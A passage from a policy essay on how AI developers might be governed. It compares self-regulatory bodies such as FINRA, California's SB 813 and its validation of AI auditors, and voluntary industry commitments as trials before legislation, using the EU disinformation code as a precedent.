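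This model still fails when large members gain too much influence. In 1996 the commission found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to stop dealers on the Nasdaq market from coordinating the prices they quoted, and that the dealers had too much say in how it was run. Two finance professors had exposed the pattern two years earlier using ordinary price data. FINRA now has more public than industry members on its board. It also has about 3,000 member firms, so it can withstand opposition from almost any one of them. An AI body might depend on half a dozen companies for most of its money and nearly all of its technical knowledge.

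The nuclear operators' institute worked with companies in charge, but an accident at one operator could put the others out of business, and a federal commission could close a plant. AI developers face some of the same danger, since a catastrophe would probably bring harsh regulation for all of them, but they have more to gain from a rival's delay than nuclear operators do. An engineer who votes to hold back a competitor's model may be acting out of caution or to help their own company, and outsiders could not tell which. The body would therefore need its own permanent staff to do the testing.

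Co-regulation of AI would also need an equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise but no power to approve rules or hear appeals, so Congress would have to create that power. Without a statute, the companies in the CNN-reported talks could build a useful testing laboratory, but a member that disliked its results could leave.

### California's SB 813

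As introduced in 2025, SB 813 closely resembled a regulatory market. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from injury lawsuits. Supporters hoped this protection would persuade companies to join a demanding scheme voluntarily. Critics replied that it would hurt victims, because a developer could use a certificate from a lenient body against them in court.

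The governor signed it in October 2026 along with related legislation. Crowell & Moring says these new laws create a process to validate AI auditors. This partly answers Desai's question about the accord. The public would have more reason to trust an audit if the signatory hired a validated auditor, and a signatory that hired somebody else would have to explain why.

Validation can establish that an auditor is competent and has no obvious conflict of interest, but it can't by itself secure access to a company's records or stop the company from replacing an auditor who finds too many problems. It works best together with a law like Illinois', which requires companies to undergo an audit. The state of the science also limits what validation can establish. An agency can examine whether auditors know how to check test records and access logs, but an examination on the risk of losing control of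 a model would only test familiarity with current opinion.

| | Licensed private regulators | Supervised industry body | Validated auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator expertise | Strong in the private firms, but government needs enough to judge them | Strong if it has permanent staff, with the same need in government | Helps to identify competent auditors |
| Mutual trust | Likely to be good, perhaps too good | Depends on keeping rivals away from secrets | Little direct effect |
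| Information flow | Good if a licence requires reports to government | Good among members if the law requires disclosure | Better evidence, if companies grant access |
| Independence | Weak if developers choose and pay | Weak if a few companies dominate | Better, though clients may still choose |
| Credible sanctions | Loss of licence for the regulator, with penalties needed for developers too | Fines or exclusion, if membership is compulsory | None for the developer unless another law adds them |

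### Voluntary promises as trials before law

Supporters of voluntary promises can point to SB 53. Developers were already writing safety frameworks before California and the European Union expected them to, so legislators could read a dozen real examples before deciding what to require. A law written in 2022 could hardly have asked for such frameworks, because nobody had invented them yet.

Laws written early can miss the most important developments. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. In the United States, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological change had made a congressional task force's legislative ideas obsolete less than two years after it reported. Thresholds based on computing power may also become outdated. When California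 chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it seemed to identify the most dangerous models, but developers keep finding ways to make models more capable with less training.

Delaying legislation has its own drawbacks, and the technology will keep changing whenever legislators act. The White House presented the 2023 commitments as a bridge to regulation, but more than three years later the federal government had replaced them with another set of voluntary commitments. The first set may not have delayed a law, since Congress has struggled to agree on technology legislation of every kind, including a general privacy statute. But politicians who want to avoid a law can point to a signed accord, and companies can offer one when the pressure is greatest. The new commitments came in September 2026, after a summer of incidents and while several bills were under discussion. That timing is equally consistent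 with an attempt to avoid a law and a sincere trial of voluntary commitments.

A real trial of voluntary commitments has to produce results that can change someone's mind. The 2023 commitments had no monitoring or review date, and companies have revised their frameworks without clearly announcing many of the changes. The accord's December and January deadlines are an improvement. The administration could also set a date for publishing what each company has done, and say in advance which failures would lead it to support legislation. Segerson and Miceli's model suggests that companies would take the trial more seriously if they expected it to end in a law.

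Legislators can also write into law duties to keep records, report incidents, protect employees who speak up and admit an inspector, which are unlikely to become obsolete when the next model appears. They can leave test methods and risk thresholds, which might become obsolete, to a code that experts revise. The AI Act has this structure, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

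The EU has already given a voluntary code legal weight. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a code of practice against disinformation that carried no penalties. The European Commission reviewed it two years later and found uneven reporting and vague commitments, and the signatories agreed a stricter version in 2022. Twitter withdrew in May 2023, but from late August that year the Digital Services Act still required it and the other largest platforms to reduce the same kind of risk. The stricter code became part of the Act's framework in July 2025, so following it helps a platform show that it complies with the Act.

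The trial stage had given the Commission several years of evidence about what platforms would report and where they fell short. Platforms also withdrew some promises as the code came closer to having legal force. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube, and that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the change took effect. It had been able to sign those commitments for years without fully carrying them out.
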